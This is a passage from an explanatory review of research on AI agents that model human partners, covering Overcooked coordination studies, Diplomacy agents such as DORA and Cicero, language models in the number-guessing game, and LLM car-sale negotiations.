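The researchers then recruited 60 people, each of whom played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored significantly higher than the self-play agents (p = .01), and in some kitchens a person paired with it outscored two people playing together. The advantage was smaller than in simulation, probably because people raised the self-play agents' scores by learning to work around them. In the smallest kitchen, those agents kept to one route to the serving counter even when a person was in the way, and people learned to stand elsewhere. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they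 tended to act as if traffic moved in one direction and kept colliding with the person until the person gave way.

The result also depends on which games are counted. Carroll and colleagues left out 41 games, including many in which the participants mostly got in the agent's way, apparently to see what would break it. With those games included, the advantage over self-play just misses statistical significance (p = .06). Leaving them out makes sense for measuring how well two willing cooks work together, but some people will test a machine's limits, as the pedestrians did with Soni and Fox's vehicle.

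Gessler and colleagues later asked why separately trained agents fail together in these kitchens. The agents may have learned clashing conventions, or a partner's slightly different movements may lead an agent into situations it has never seen, where it does something useless. To separate these explanations, the researchers trained a second group of agents that began their practice games from situations that had come up when different agents played together. These agents still practised only with copies of themselves, so they had no chance to agree on conventions with other agents.

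| Kitchen | Standard training, own copy | Standard training, other agents | Varied starts, own copy | Varied starts, other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Varied starts removed most of the gap in Forced Coordination and over half of it in Counter Circuit. Gessler and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar situations, rather than clashing conventions, cause most of the failures, and that the original Overcooked is a poor test of coordination. The distinction matters for choosing a remedy, but both problems come from training with a partner who never does anything unexpected.

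Agents that play well with each other in the table can still be wrong about how people play. In Cramped Room, separately trained agents play together almost perfectly, yet that is one of the kitchens where Carroll's participants did better with the agent trained on human data. Gessler and colleagues tried Carroll's agents there themselves and found that even the ones trained with a human model stopped making progress if a person left plates on several counters.

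### Practising with worse partners

If the problem is that an agent's training partner never does anything unexpected, an obvious remedy is to train the agent with many different partners. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) did this in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, using a method called Fictitious Co-Play. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play and saved three versions of each: untrained, half-trained and fully trained. They then trained a new agent to play as well as it could with any of these 96 partners, which were frozen so that only the new agent could adapt.

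The weak practice partners mattered most. With a simulated human, the agent and its partner averaged 10.6 deliveries per game, but only 4.7 when Strouse and colleagues used only fully trained practice partners. With an untrained partner, which acts more or less at random, the same change reduced deliveries from 8.6 to 1.0. Adding more practice partners helped less. Going from 4 to 32 raised deliveries with the simulated human from 8.4 to 10.6, and going to 128 raised them only to 10.8.

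In a study where 114 people each played 20 one-minute games, the Fictitious Co-Play agent scored significantly higher than self-play agents and an agent trained with a model of human play. People also preferred it, although its lead over the agent trained with the human model was narrow (p = .047). In kitchens with two pots, the Fictitious Co-Play agent used both about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one. One participant said some partners "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way".

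This doesn't prove that human data is unnecessary, because a better human model might have closed the gap. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per kitchen, about a third as many as Carroll, and used half of them to build the practice partner.

The practice partners also differed in skill but not in what they wanted. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a Fictitious Co-Play agent in a version of *Overcooked* with both onions and tomatoes, working with a person who prefers to cook tomato soup. The agent adds onions to the person's tomatoes anyway, which makes a soup that no customer ordered. All of its practice partners had been trying to earn the most points, so it had learned to work with unskilled partners but not with partners who had a different plan.

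### Expecting the partner to read the agent's intentions

An agent can model human habits accurately and still miss that people watch it and adjust. Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, give an example in which a person and an AI have to fetch a hydrant and a fire extinguisher, one each, without talking. If the AI assumes the person will go for the nearer tool, the hydrant, it makes a long trip to the extinguisher. But if the person can see where the AI is going, the AI can head for the hydrant and leave the extinguisher to the person, which is quicker for both.

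Yu and colleagues adapted level-k reasoning to model this. Their level-0 player pursues its goal the way real people do, mistakes included. They trained this model on games by 190 people, and it predicted 79% of people's moves in new games, compared with 45% for a model that assumed everyone takes the shortest path. Their level-1 player watches the agent and works out its goal, on the assumption that the agent moves like a level-0 player. After each move, the level-1 player updates the probability of each goal g:

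belief in g ∝ prior belief in g × probability of the observed moves if the goal were g

Say a person thinks the agent is equally likely to be heading for a star or a triangle. A typical player would step left 60% of the time on the way to the star and 30% of the time on the way to the triangle. After the agent steps left twice, the odds favor the star 0.36 to 0.09, so the person now thinks the star is 80% likely.

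The researchers trained one agent to work with level-0 players and another to work with level-1 players, then tested both in a simple grid game. Each player could reach two goals, and the pair scored if both reached the same kind of goal without colliding. With simulated partners, the average scores were:

| Simulated partner | Self-play agent | Fictitious Co-Play | Agent trained for level 0 | Agent trained for level 1 |
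|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0, ignores the agent's goal | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Level 1, infers the agent's goal | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

The agent trained for level 1 gains a lot if its partner is watching and loses a little if not. In a test with 400 people, it scored significantly higher than all the other agents, which suggests that enough of the people were watching. Fictitious Co-Play and the agent trained for level 0 did not differ significantly, so varied partners were again about as useful as a model of human habits.

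People who were shown the moves of agents that had not learned to make their goals obvious identified the goal only 55 to 60% of the time, little better than guessing. Conditions were favourable, since the players could see each other's every move and had little else to look at, so an agent that relies on people to infer its intentions has to make them clear.

### An agent without human data plays Diplomacy

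In the board game *Diplomacy*, seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player wins by controlling 18 of them. Everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. An attack on an equally strong defender fails unless another unit supports it, and that unit often belongs to another player. In the full game, players negotiate in private before each turn, but they don't have to keep their promises. In the "no-press" version, they can't send messages and have to infer each other's intentions from moves.

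In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) introduced an agent called DORA, which learned the no-press game entirely by self-play. It played a two-player version, France against Austria, at a superhuman level. They then trained DORA on the seven-player game and had it play against agents trained on human games. (One well-known agent of this kind, DipNet, learned from more than 150,000 human games, as Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, describe.)

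An agent based on human data did extremely badly when it played with six DORA agents, but a single DORA agent also underperformed when it played with six agents based on human data. The first result suggests that DORA was not simply the weaker player. The researchers conclude that self-play had led DORA to a different equilibrium, one that works only when most of the players share it. DORA's success in the two-player game also makes it unlikely that the rules or the enormous number of possible moves caused it to underperform.

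All of these opponents were programs, so the experiment does not directly measure how DORA would do against people. But it suggests that more self-play would not have helped, because DORA had already learned to play very well with copies of itself.

### Searching for good moves near human ones

Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) report that agents drift away from human conventions as they improve through self-play, even when they start from a model of human play. Their solution, which extends an earlier method called piKL, keeps pulling the agent back towards human play while it searches for better moves.

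Let τ(a) be the probability that a human would choose action a, according to an imitation model, and let Q(a) be the estimated value of that action given what the other players are likely to do. The agent chooses its own probabilities, π(a), to maximise

Σ π(a)Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a))

The first sum is the expected value of the agent's move. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the agent's play is from human play, and is zero when they are identical. The number λ sets the price of departing from human play. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero, while keeping the probabilities adding up to 1, gives

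π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

So the agent starts with the human probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the value of the move. Suppose humans choose a conventional move 90% of the time and an unusual move, worth 0.1 more, 10% of the time. With λ = 1, the agent picks the unusual move 11% of the time, almost the same as humans. With λ = 0.1 it does so 23% of the time, and with λ = 0.01 more than 99.9% of the time. The agent therefore imitates humans when λ is large and pursues value with little regard for convention when λ is small. But if humans would never make a move, so that τ(a) = 0, the agent will never make it either, whatever λ is.

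The method also applies this formula to the other six players. In each round of the search, the agent adjusts every player's probabilities in response to everyone else's, so its forecasts stay close to what people do while leaning towards what would benefit each player. Since some people stick to convention more than others, the version in the 2022 paper draws λ from a range of values instead of using a single value. When the agent picks its own move, it uses a low λ, so it looks for the move that does best against players it expects to act roughly like people. Using a low λ for everyone would bring back DORA's problem, because the agent would expect its neighbours to find and play whatever its own search rated best.

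The researchers used this method to train an agent called Diplodocus and entered two versions in a no-press tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, all anonymous. The two versions had the highest average scores of the 48 participants who played more than two games. They ranked first and third by Elo rating, which accounts for opponents' strength.

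Later in 2022, Meta presented Cicero, which played the full game and negotiated with people in English. It forecast each player's moves from the position and the conversation so far, again with a search that stayed close to human play. The search also considered what each move was worth to the player making it, so Cicero did not automatically predict that players would do what they had promised in the chat. In 40 games in an online league, Cicero's average score was 25.8%, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. An equal split between seven players would be 14.3%. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

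### Language-model agents in 2025 and 2026

Diplodocus and Cicero learned from large collections of human Diplomacy games. General-purpose language models are trained on a great deal of text about how people negotiate, and researchers have begun to test whether they can play without special training. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tested each model as France in 20 full games, with three rounds of negotiation per turn, against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. OpenAI's o3 typically built up a large military while staying on good terms with the other players. Using the same opponents makes the models easy to compare, but a high score might only mean that a model is good at persuading Devstral-Small, which may accept deals that a person would turn down.

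*SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models from 2024 and early 2025 on a range of tasks, including Diplomacy. Besides who won, it measured how often other players accepted a model's proposals and whether its messages took the other side's point of view. Most models did poorly at cooperation and negotiation, and dealing with many players could disrupt the reasoning of models that otherwise planned well. The models tested are now well behind the best ones.

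*Towards Foresighted AI Cooperators with LLM-driven Decision-Time Planning*, by Jing, Li and colleagues, presented at a conference in May 2026, describes an Overcooked agent that treats its partner's choices separately from its own. One language model predicts what the partner will do next from examples of what the partner has done so far, and another predicts how the kitchen will change. The agent simulates many possible futures for each available action and chooses the action with the best average result. The first model gets more examples as the game goes on, so its forecasts can adjust when a partner changes habits. With models of fewer than 10 billion parameters, this method generally beat earlier ones when the agent worked with unfamiliar simulated partners, and more simulation improved the results further.

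In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) instead had language models write a program to play the game. Each model had up to two hours to write and improve its program, and could test the program only with copies of itself. But the researchers told each model to aim for a program that would work well with partner programs that others had written independently.

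They used OvercookedV2, which Gessler and colleagues designed to require real coordination by hiding information from the players. In some of its kitchens, the cooks have to work out a way of signalling to each other during the game. Delivering the wrong dish costs points, so scores can be negative. In one such kitchen, the average scores were:

| Method | With own copy | With separately produced agents |
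|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 145 | −81 |
| Self-play with varied starts | 161 | −55 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 35 | 6 |
| Programs by GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 161 | 155 |
| Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 174 | 172 |

Varied starts worked well in the original kitchens but hardly help here. Fictitious Co-Play avoids a collapse mainly because it achieves very little with any partner. The programs written by language models nearly eliminate the gap, and they also work with programs written by other companies' models. Some of them check whether the partner is following the expected convention and, if not, try to establish a new one. While developing its programs, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote alternative partners to test them against, which added the variety that self-play lacks.

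Another experiment by Chirra and colleagues suggests that greater capability does not by itself remove the error. They gave the same models the same time and tools, but asked them to maximise the score with a copy. The more capable models scored higher with their copies and showed a larger gap between those scores and their scores with other partners. Greater ability made the models better at whichever task they had, including relying on a partner identical to themselves.

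Shared training data may also help these programs guess each other's conventions. None of the partners were people. The test that came closest used Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25, in which players can't see their own cards and give each other hints about them. One partner was a bot that follows conventions human players have written down. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 14.9 with this bot when the model had no description of the conventions and 20.3 when it did, which is close to the 21.1 the bot scores with a copy of itself. Unlike the bot, a person who had agreed to the same conventions might still forget one or misread a hint.

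## The number-guessing game and how much reasoning language models expect of people

In Overcooked and Diplomacy, an agent's score depends on many things besides how well it predicts the other players. The number-guessing game removes most of them. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 without seeing the other guesses, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The only difficulty is judging how many steps of reasoning the other players will take.

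### Why reasoning too far loses

Suppose level-0 players guess at random, so that their guesses average 50. A level-1 player expects this and picks two-thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player picks two-thirds of that, 22.2, and a level-3 player picks 14.8. The guesses keep falling towards 0, which is the Nash equilibrium: if everyone picks 0, two-thirds of the average is also 0. (If only whole numbers are allowed, everyone picking 1 is an equilibrium too, because 1 is closer to 0.67 than 0 is.)

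Real players stop far short of this. When the economist Rosemarie Nagel ran the game with students in a 1995 study, their average guess was 36.7. Nobody chose 0, and only 6% guessed below 10, according to *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025).

If people average about 37, the target is about 24.7, and the different levels do as follows:

| Player | Guess | Distance from the target of 24.7 |
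|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 50 | 25.3 |
| Level 1 | 33.3 | 8.7 |
| Level 2 | 22.2 | 2.4 |
| Level 3 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0 | 24.7 |

Players who reason at level 2 do best, and those at level 3 do worse than those at level 1. A player who works out the equilibrium does hardly better than one who doesn't reason at all. Guessing 0 here is a form of assumed compliance, because it relies on nearly everyone else reasoning as far.

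### What five models guessed

Alekseenko and colleagues took sixteen versions of the game from five earlier studies of human players and ran each version 50 times with each of five language models. The versions differed in group size, the fraction of the average that won, and the description of the opponents. Four versions used groups of about 18 and have a known human average. The third column below multiplies that average by the winning fraction, which gives roughly the number a player should have picked.

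| Opponents, winning fraction | People's average | Target | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates, 1/2 | 27.1 | 13.5 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 12.7 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Undergraduates, 2/3 | 36.7 | 24.5 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 16.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| First-year economics students, 2/3 | 29.3 | 19.5 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 20.6 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
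| Academic conference audiences, 2/3 | 19.0 | 12.7 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 15.3 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

The models nearly always guessed lower than people did. Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that the models tend to see their competitors as more sophisticated than human players do. But a good player should guess lower than the average person. Of the 20 model averages in the table, 11 are below the target and 9 are above it. In Nagel's two-thirds game, the two GPT models came within 2.5 points of the target, while the average student missed it by 12.

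Llama is the clear exception. Its guesses were below the target in every row, and close to 0 in three of them. Alekseenko and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the models' explanations by type, and 487 of Llama's 800 reached the equilibrium, compared with 16 of Claude's. Size made a large difference in a separate test of older Llama models on Nagel's two-thirds game. The 70-billion-parameter model guessed too high, averaging 34.1, and the 405-billion-parameter model guessed too low, averaging 17.7.

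The prompt makes even Llama's result hard to interpret. Alekseenko and colleagues told each model that it was in the same group as its opponents and had "the same skills, knowledge, level of intelligence, education". A player who takes this literally should expect the others to reason the same way and choose the same number, and 0 is the only number equal to two-thirds of itself. So Llama may have overestimated students or just followed its instructions. It's also unclear whether the models were supposed to win or to play as a student would. In Nagel's game, 22 is a good answer for a model trying to win but about 15 too low for one imitating a typical student.

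The models adjusted their guesses to their opponents. All five guessed lower against conference audiences than against students, and lower against people who score well on a test of careful thinking than against those who score badly. When the winning fraction was two-thirds, Claude averaged 8.5 against the high scorers and 27.9 against the low scorers. These differences mostly remained when the researchers reworded the prompt or disguised the game as a television show in which contestants put stones into a pot. However, Llama then averaged 0 in ten of the sixteen versions.

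Two of the sixteen versions had only two players. The average of two numbers lies halfway between them, so two-thirds of it is always nearer the lower one, and the lower guess always wins. A player who picks 0 can't lose, whatever the opponent does, so 0 is a weakly dominant strategy. A player who sees this doesn't need to predict the opponent's guess.

None of the models' 500 answers gave this explanation. People find it hard too. In the original study, 10% of students and 37% of conference professionals chose 0. But adjusting to their opponents now made the models' guesses worse. Llama's average guess was 0.9 against professionals and 18.7 against first-year students. It moved away from 0, a guess that could not lose, because it expected the students to be weaker players.

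### When the opponents are human

A simpler prompt gives a better test of what models expect from people. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, had 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play the two-thirds game against "humans", "other AI models" and "AI models like you", 50 times each. The prompt didn't mention equal skill with the humans.

For 21 of the models, mostly the more advanced ones, the typical guess was 20 against humans and 0 against AIs. A guess of 20 is the best response if people's guesses average 30. It would have been 4.5 points below the target in Nagel's game and half a point from the target with the economics students. So when the opponents were explicitly human, most of these models overestimated people's reasoning slightly or not at all.

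Kim interprets the difference between the conditions as a sign of self-awareness, which seems too strong a conclusion. A model could produce the same pattern just by having learned the common idea that computers are logical and people are not. But the guesses of 0 against "AI models like you" fit the suspicion that Alekseenko's equal-skills instruction pushed some models towards 0.

Kim's models date from October 2025 or earlier. The closest evidence on newer models comes from *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which compared 20 models with records of people playing economic games online. In the one-round version of the guessing game, the researchers told each model only that it would play with a number of "other players". They then measured the Wasserstein distance between the models' guesses and the people's, which is the average distance the guesses in one set would have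 to move to match the other.

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra both scored 35.5. A model that always guesses 0 would have a distance equal to people's average guess, which is usually around 35.5 in this game. So both models probably answered 0 every time, or nearly every time. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.7, the older GPT-4.1 scored 25.1, and Claude Opus 5 scored 19.1.

The GPT models can describe how people play fairly well, but their own choices don't seem to reflect this when they are simply asked to play. When Huang and colleagues asked models to describe the whole range of human choices instead of making a choice themselves, the average distance across all their games fell from 24.9 to 6.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 31.4 to 9.4 for GPT-5.4. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because in the first test nobody had told the models that their opponents were people or asked them to imitate people.

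Huang and colleagues also had the models try to win against the recorded human guesses, this time with the results of earlier rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did best, each winning 17% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.4, both newer reasoning models, won 10% and 8%. More reasoning doesn't seem to have helped, since GPT-4.1 doesn't reason at length before answering. The researchers don't report the group sizes, so it's unclear whether the models beat chance. In a group of six, a player no better than the rest would win about 17% of the time.

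It therefore remains unclear whether the newest models still overestimate their opponents' reasoning when they know those opponents are human. Kim's result suggests that telling a model who its opponents are removes most of the overestimate, while the GPT-5.4 and 5.6 results suggest that it can return in full when the opponents aren't specified.

### Working out how far an opponent reasons

One weakness of the guessing game as a test of language models is that economists have written about it for decades, so a model may have memorized the usual answers. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, designed games to avoid this problem. They also wanted each level of reasoning to lead to a different move, which doesn't happen in many games. When two players divide a set of items, for example, a level-1 player claims whatever the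 level-0 player leaves, so a level-2 player claims the same items as the level-0 player.

In one of the games, five players sit in a ring and each picks a number from 1 to 20. Players earn the number they pick, plus 10 if it is exactly 3 below their left neighbour's, or plus 3 if it is exactly 7 above their right neighbour's. Starting from 20, players at successive levels of reasoning pick 17, 14 and 11. At the next level they pick 18, because 18 with the bonus of 3 earns 21, while 8 with the bonus of 10 earns 18. A model therefore can't get every answer right by subtracting 3 each time.

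Zhang and Sarkar tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on four such games at up to ten levels of reasoning. When the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned, the models usually replied correctly. Their mistakes came from taking the wrong number of reasoning steps, not from miscalculating a best response. When the models had to infer the opponent's level from 30 of its past moves, accuracy fell sharply, though the size of the drop varied by game. A planner that interacts with strangers, such as a self-driving car among other drivers, must almost always infer how deeply they reason.

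GPT-5 did better at a similar task in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026). It adapted well to opponents at every level of reasoning, while human participants and a DeepSeek model coped with simple opponents but struggled with sophisticated ones. GPT-5 also tracked its opponents' level more accurately than people did. So at least some models can learn during play how deeply an opponent reasons, although a one-off guess or a merge on a motorway has no earlier rounds to learn from.

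Teo (2026) argues in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* that models don't adjust in this way. The paper is a working draft that tests only Qwen 2.5, a family of small open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In a single round of the guessing game, each model kept to one or two numbers, whereas people's guesses spread across several levels of reasoning. Increasing the randomness of a model's answers only widened the spread around its usual number.

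The evidence about repeated play comes from a different game. Four players each receive 20 tokens per round for ten rounds and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 to every player, so the contributor loses 0.6 but the group receives 1.6 in total. People typically start by contributing about half their tokens and give less as the game goes on. In the data Teo used, their contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round. The models' average contributions rose slightly at every model size. Even when Teo pointed out that it was the final round, when a selfish player has no reason left to cooperate, the largest model nearly always contributed its usual amount.

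Teo concludes that the models pick a level of reasoning to suit the type of game and then keep to it. But each model played in a group with copies of itself. People's contributions fall partly because some players give little and others respond by giving less, and a group of identical players may never start that process. When Teo told the largest model what the others were contributing on average, it adjusted its own contribution about as much as people do. Its steady contributions may therefore have been a reasonable response to steady partners. Teo also acknowledges that in another benchmark, larger models did stop cooperating in the last round.

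### Predicting which gambles people will take

The guessing game is unusual because economists have documented people's mistakes in it very thoroughly. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested a more everyday kind of decision, such as whether a person would rather have $5 for certain or a 60% chance of $10. The gamble is worth $6 on average, so someone who maximises expected value takes it, but many people would prefer the certain $5.

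The researchers used 9,831 choices of this kind from a public dataset, each answered by at least 15 people, and asked five models to predict what a person would choose. They then compared the predictions with what people chose and with the option that had the higher expected value. When the models reasoned step by step, the correlations were:

| Model | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with highest expected value |
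|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| People | – | 0.48 |

The two GPT models predicted that people would maximise expected value almost every time, but people do so much less consistently. More capable models made predictions that were much closer to the rational rule but only a little closer to people's actual choices. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead, its predictions were less rational and closer to what humans had chosen.

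The models also made point predictions when they reasoned step by step. They gave the same answer every time, so if 60% of people took a gamble, the models still forecast that either everyone or no one would. With reasoning, Llama 3 70B got better at identifying the more popular option, and its correlation with people's choices rose from 0.53 to 0.62. But it got worse at estimating how many people chose that option, and its mean squared error rose from 0.114 to 0.163.

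All of these models are now old, but newer models' responses still vary less than people's. In Huang's tests, the leading general-purpose models of 2025 and 2026 reproduced only 53 to 70% of the standard deviation in people's responses.

Liu and colleagues also found that people make the same mistake about each other. Earlier psychological research had found that people interpret each other's choices as if they were rational. Liu and colleagues gave the models 47 problems from one such study, in which an observer infers what someone likes from their choices between sets of objects. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with those of human observers. The error is therefore hard to catch, because people who check whether a model's predictions seem realistic will tend to approve of predictions that overstate how rational people are.

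People sometimes underestimate each other instead. Nagel's students guessed 36.7 on average, which is a best response to opponents who average 55, but their opponents actually averaged 36.7. Some of the students were probably guessing at random, but as a group they expected too little reasoning from each other.

### How people play against language models

People also have to judge how far a language model will reason. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play the two-thirds game in groups of three for a £3 prize, first against other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude. The students' guesses averaged 29 against people and 23 against the models. The share who picked 0 rose from 4% to 15%.

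Of the 11 students who picked 0 against the models, six said they expected the models to reason their way to 0. Another four expected the models to cooperate, with all players choosing 0 and sharing the prize. Both models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, had picked 50. They were already dated when the students played in April 2024. The students who picked 0 still won, because any lower number wins when the other two players both choose 50.

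Some of the six-point drop may have come from practice, since everyone played against people first. Without the session in which the comparable game against people was the first task, the drop shrinks to 4.1 points and is no longer statistically significant. The increase in zeros was a little more robust to this exclusion, but it comes from very few students.

If the effect is real, it creates a problem for planners that learn from records of people dealing with each other. The same people may act differently once they know they are dealing with a machine, and how they act will depend on their beliefs about machines, which may be years out of date.

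People don't always change their strategies when they play against language models, though. *Not Yet* (2026) describes tournaments of Colonel Blotto, a game in which each side divides its troops among several battlefields and wins those where it sends more. People beat the models, and they played them in much the same way as they played other people. This may be because Colonel Blotto has no obvious response to a more logical opponent. In the guessing game, someone who expects such an opponent can guess lower, but in Colonel Blotto every fixed way of dividing the troops loses to some other.

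## Language models bargaining over the price and terms of a car

In a negotiation, nothing happens unless the other side agrees, so a planner that leaves refusal out of its calculations should soon run into trouble. The simplest case is a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. One player proposes how to split 100 points, and the other accepts or refuses. If the other refuses, both get nothing. The table gives the proposer's prospects for four offers, with fictional acceptance rates:

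| Offer to the other player | Chance of acceptance | Proposer keeps, if accepted | Proposer's expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 90 | 18 |
| 30 | 70% | 70 | 49 |
| 40 | 90% | 60 | 54 |
| 50 | 98% | 50 | 49 |

The best of these offers is 40. A planner that assumes the other player will accept any positive amount offers 1 and expects to keep 99. If an offer of 1 is no more likely to be accepted than an offer of 10, this planner averages less than 20. A planner that uses point prediction treats a 70% chance of acceptance as certain, so it offers 30 and expects to keep 70, but it averages 49. An even split also averages 49. In this example, an even split gives too much away and earns the proposer 5 points less on average than the best offer, while assuming that any offer will be accepted earns at least 34 points less.

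Game theory can lead a planner to the same mistake. In this Stackelberg game, a second player who cared only about points would accept 1 point rather than get nothing. But players who also care about fairness have a higher *reservation value*, the worst deal a negotiator would still accept. In the table, 20% of players have a reservation value of 10 or less, and 2% have one above 50. The proposer can't tell which kind of player it is facing.

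A refusal doesn't usually end a real negotiation. If the proposer can make a second offer, its best plan is to offer 30 first and 50 after a refusal. This earns 63 on average, provided the other player doesn't refuse the first offer in the hope of a better one. The plan beats offering 40 once, even though the other player refuses the first offer 30% of the time. A negotiator whose offers are often refused may therefore be bargaining well.

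### A car sale with ten terms

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a language model negotiate the sale of a car, one as the buyer and the other as the seller. The two copies had to agree on ten terms: price, delivery date, down payment, trade-in allowance for the buyer's old car, car model, colour, interior, warranty, service plan and accessories. The main experiments used Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, and the researchers repeated them with DeepSeek-R1. Both models date from 2025 and are well behind today's best.

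In each trial, both sides received private weights, drawn at random, for how much they cared about each term. A contract's value to one side, U, is the sum of each term's value multiplied by its weight. The researchers set each side's reservation value, d, at the value of the worst contract it was allowed to sign, and then rescaled the results:

score = (U − d) / (highest possible U − d)

A score of 0 means the deal is no better than walking away, and 1 means it is the ideal contract. Because the reservation value was so low, almost any deal was better than none.

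Cosentino and colleagues ran 100 trials in each of four conditions, which differed in who could see a ranked summary of the other side's priorities. They prompted agents with the summary to use it by demanding something in return for whatever the other side badly needed and offering just enough to get agreement.

| Who saw the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
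| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller knew the other side's priorities, the buyer's score rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044. The buyer's gain is more than three times its standard error, and it was almost the same with DeepSeek-R1, at 0.070. The seller's loss is less certain, because it is under twice its standard error and shrank to 0.016 with DeepSeek-R1. So telling sellers the buyer's priorities helped the buyers and clearly didn't help the sellers, though it may or may not have hurt them.

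The rise in failed negotiations to 22% may not mean much, because the failure rate also varied between experiments under the same condition. When neither side was informed, 13% of negotiations failed in the first experiment and 5% in the second.

### Knowing what the other side wants

The sellers do not appear to have ignored or misunderstood the information. Cosentino and colleagues had a language model read the agents' reasoning and list what each agent believed about the other side. Informed agents formed accurate beliefs early, though sellers were slower to do so than buyers. In one trial, before anyone had made an offer, the buyer's reasoning correctly listed the seller's three top priorities: a high price, a sedan and an annual service plan. It also noted that the seller cared little about the trade-in or the down payment, so those were good terms to push for concessions on.

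The researchers then measured what the agents did with these beliefs, using two quantities for each new offer. The first is the concession to the other side:

concession = Σ max(0, d_f × Δ_f)

Here Δ_f is the change in the agent's offer on term f, on a scale from 0 to 1, and d_f is +1 or −1 depending on whether the agent believes the other side wants more or less of it. The second quantity is the agent's own gain, averaged over its K most important terms:

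own gain = (1/K) Σ sign(θ_k) × Δ_k

where θ_k is the agent's weight on term k. Say a seller believes the buyer wants a lower price and cuts it by 0.2. The concession is 0.2. If the seller's two most important terms are a high price and a low trade-in allowance, its own gain is −0.1. If it also cuts the trade-in allowance by 0.3, its own gain becomes +0.05, and it has got something for its concession.

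On turns where agents made a concession, their own gain was typically near zero or negative. When only one side was informed, that side tended to get the least in return for its concessions. The measure is a little unfair because it compares an agent's offer only with its own previous one, so it misses any favour the other side returns a turn later. But buyers don't seem to have returned many favours in the final contracts. When the two sides wanted different options for terms such as the car model, interior, warranty or service plan, the buyer got its choice in 63 to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior got about the same price, within $1,000 on average, as sellers who got their way.

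These sellers made the opposite mistake to assumed compliance. They knew what the buyer wanted and gave it away when they could have charged for it. The prompt may have encouraged this, since it instructed both sides to treat reaching a deal as important and to seriously consider reasonable offers. But buyers had the same instructions, and the Qwen buyers still tended to hold back what they thought the seller wanted. The DeepSeek buyers were more accommodating.

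Across 123 trials in which the parties negotiated over a sedan, the final price closely followed the first price proposed and had little to do with how much either side cared about price. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) describes a similar effect in simulated markets, where the first offer from one side pulled the other side's opening offers towards it, even though the other side had not yet committed to anything. A negotiator that lets the first offer settle the price makes no forecast, right or wrong, of what the other side will decide.

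### Trade plans that work against each other

The agents weren't getting enough in return for their concessions, so Cosentino and colleagues tried forcing them to ask for something back. Before each offer, an agent had to name a term it could give up with little loss and a term it wanted in return, then combine the two into a package. They then measured how far each deal was from the nearest *Pareto-efficient* contract, one that neither side can improve on without making the other worse off.

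| Condition | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Distance from an efficient contract | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed, no plan | 0.650 | 0.450 | 0.084 | 5% |
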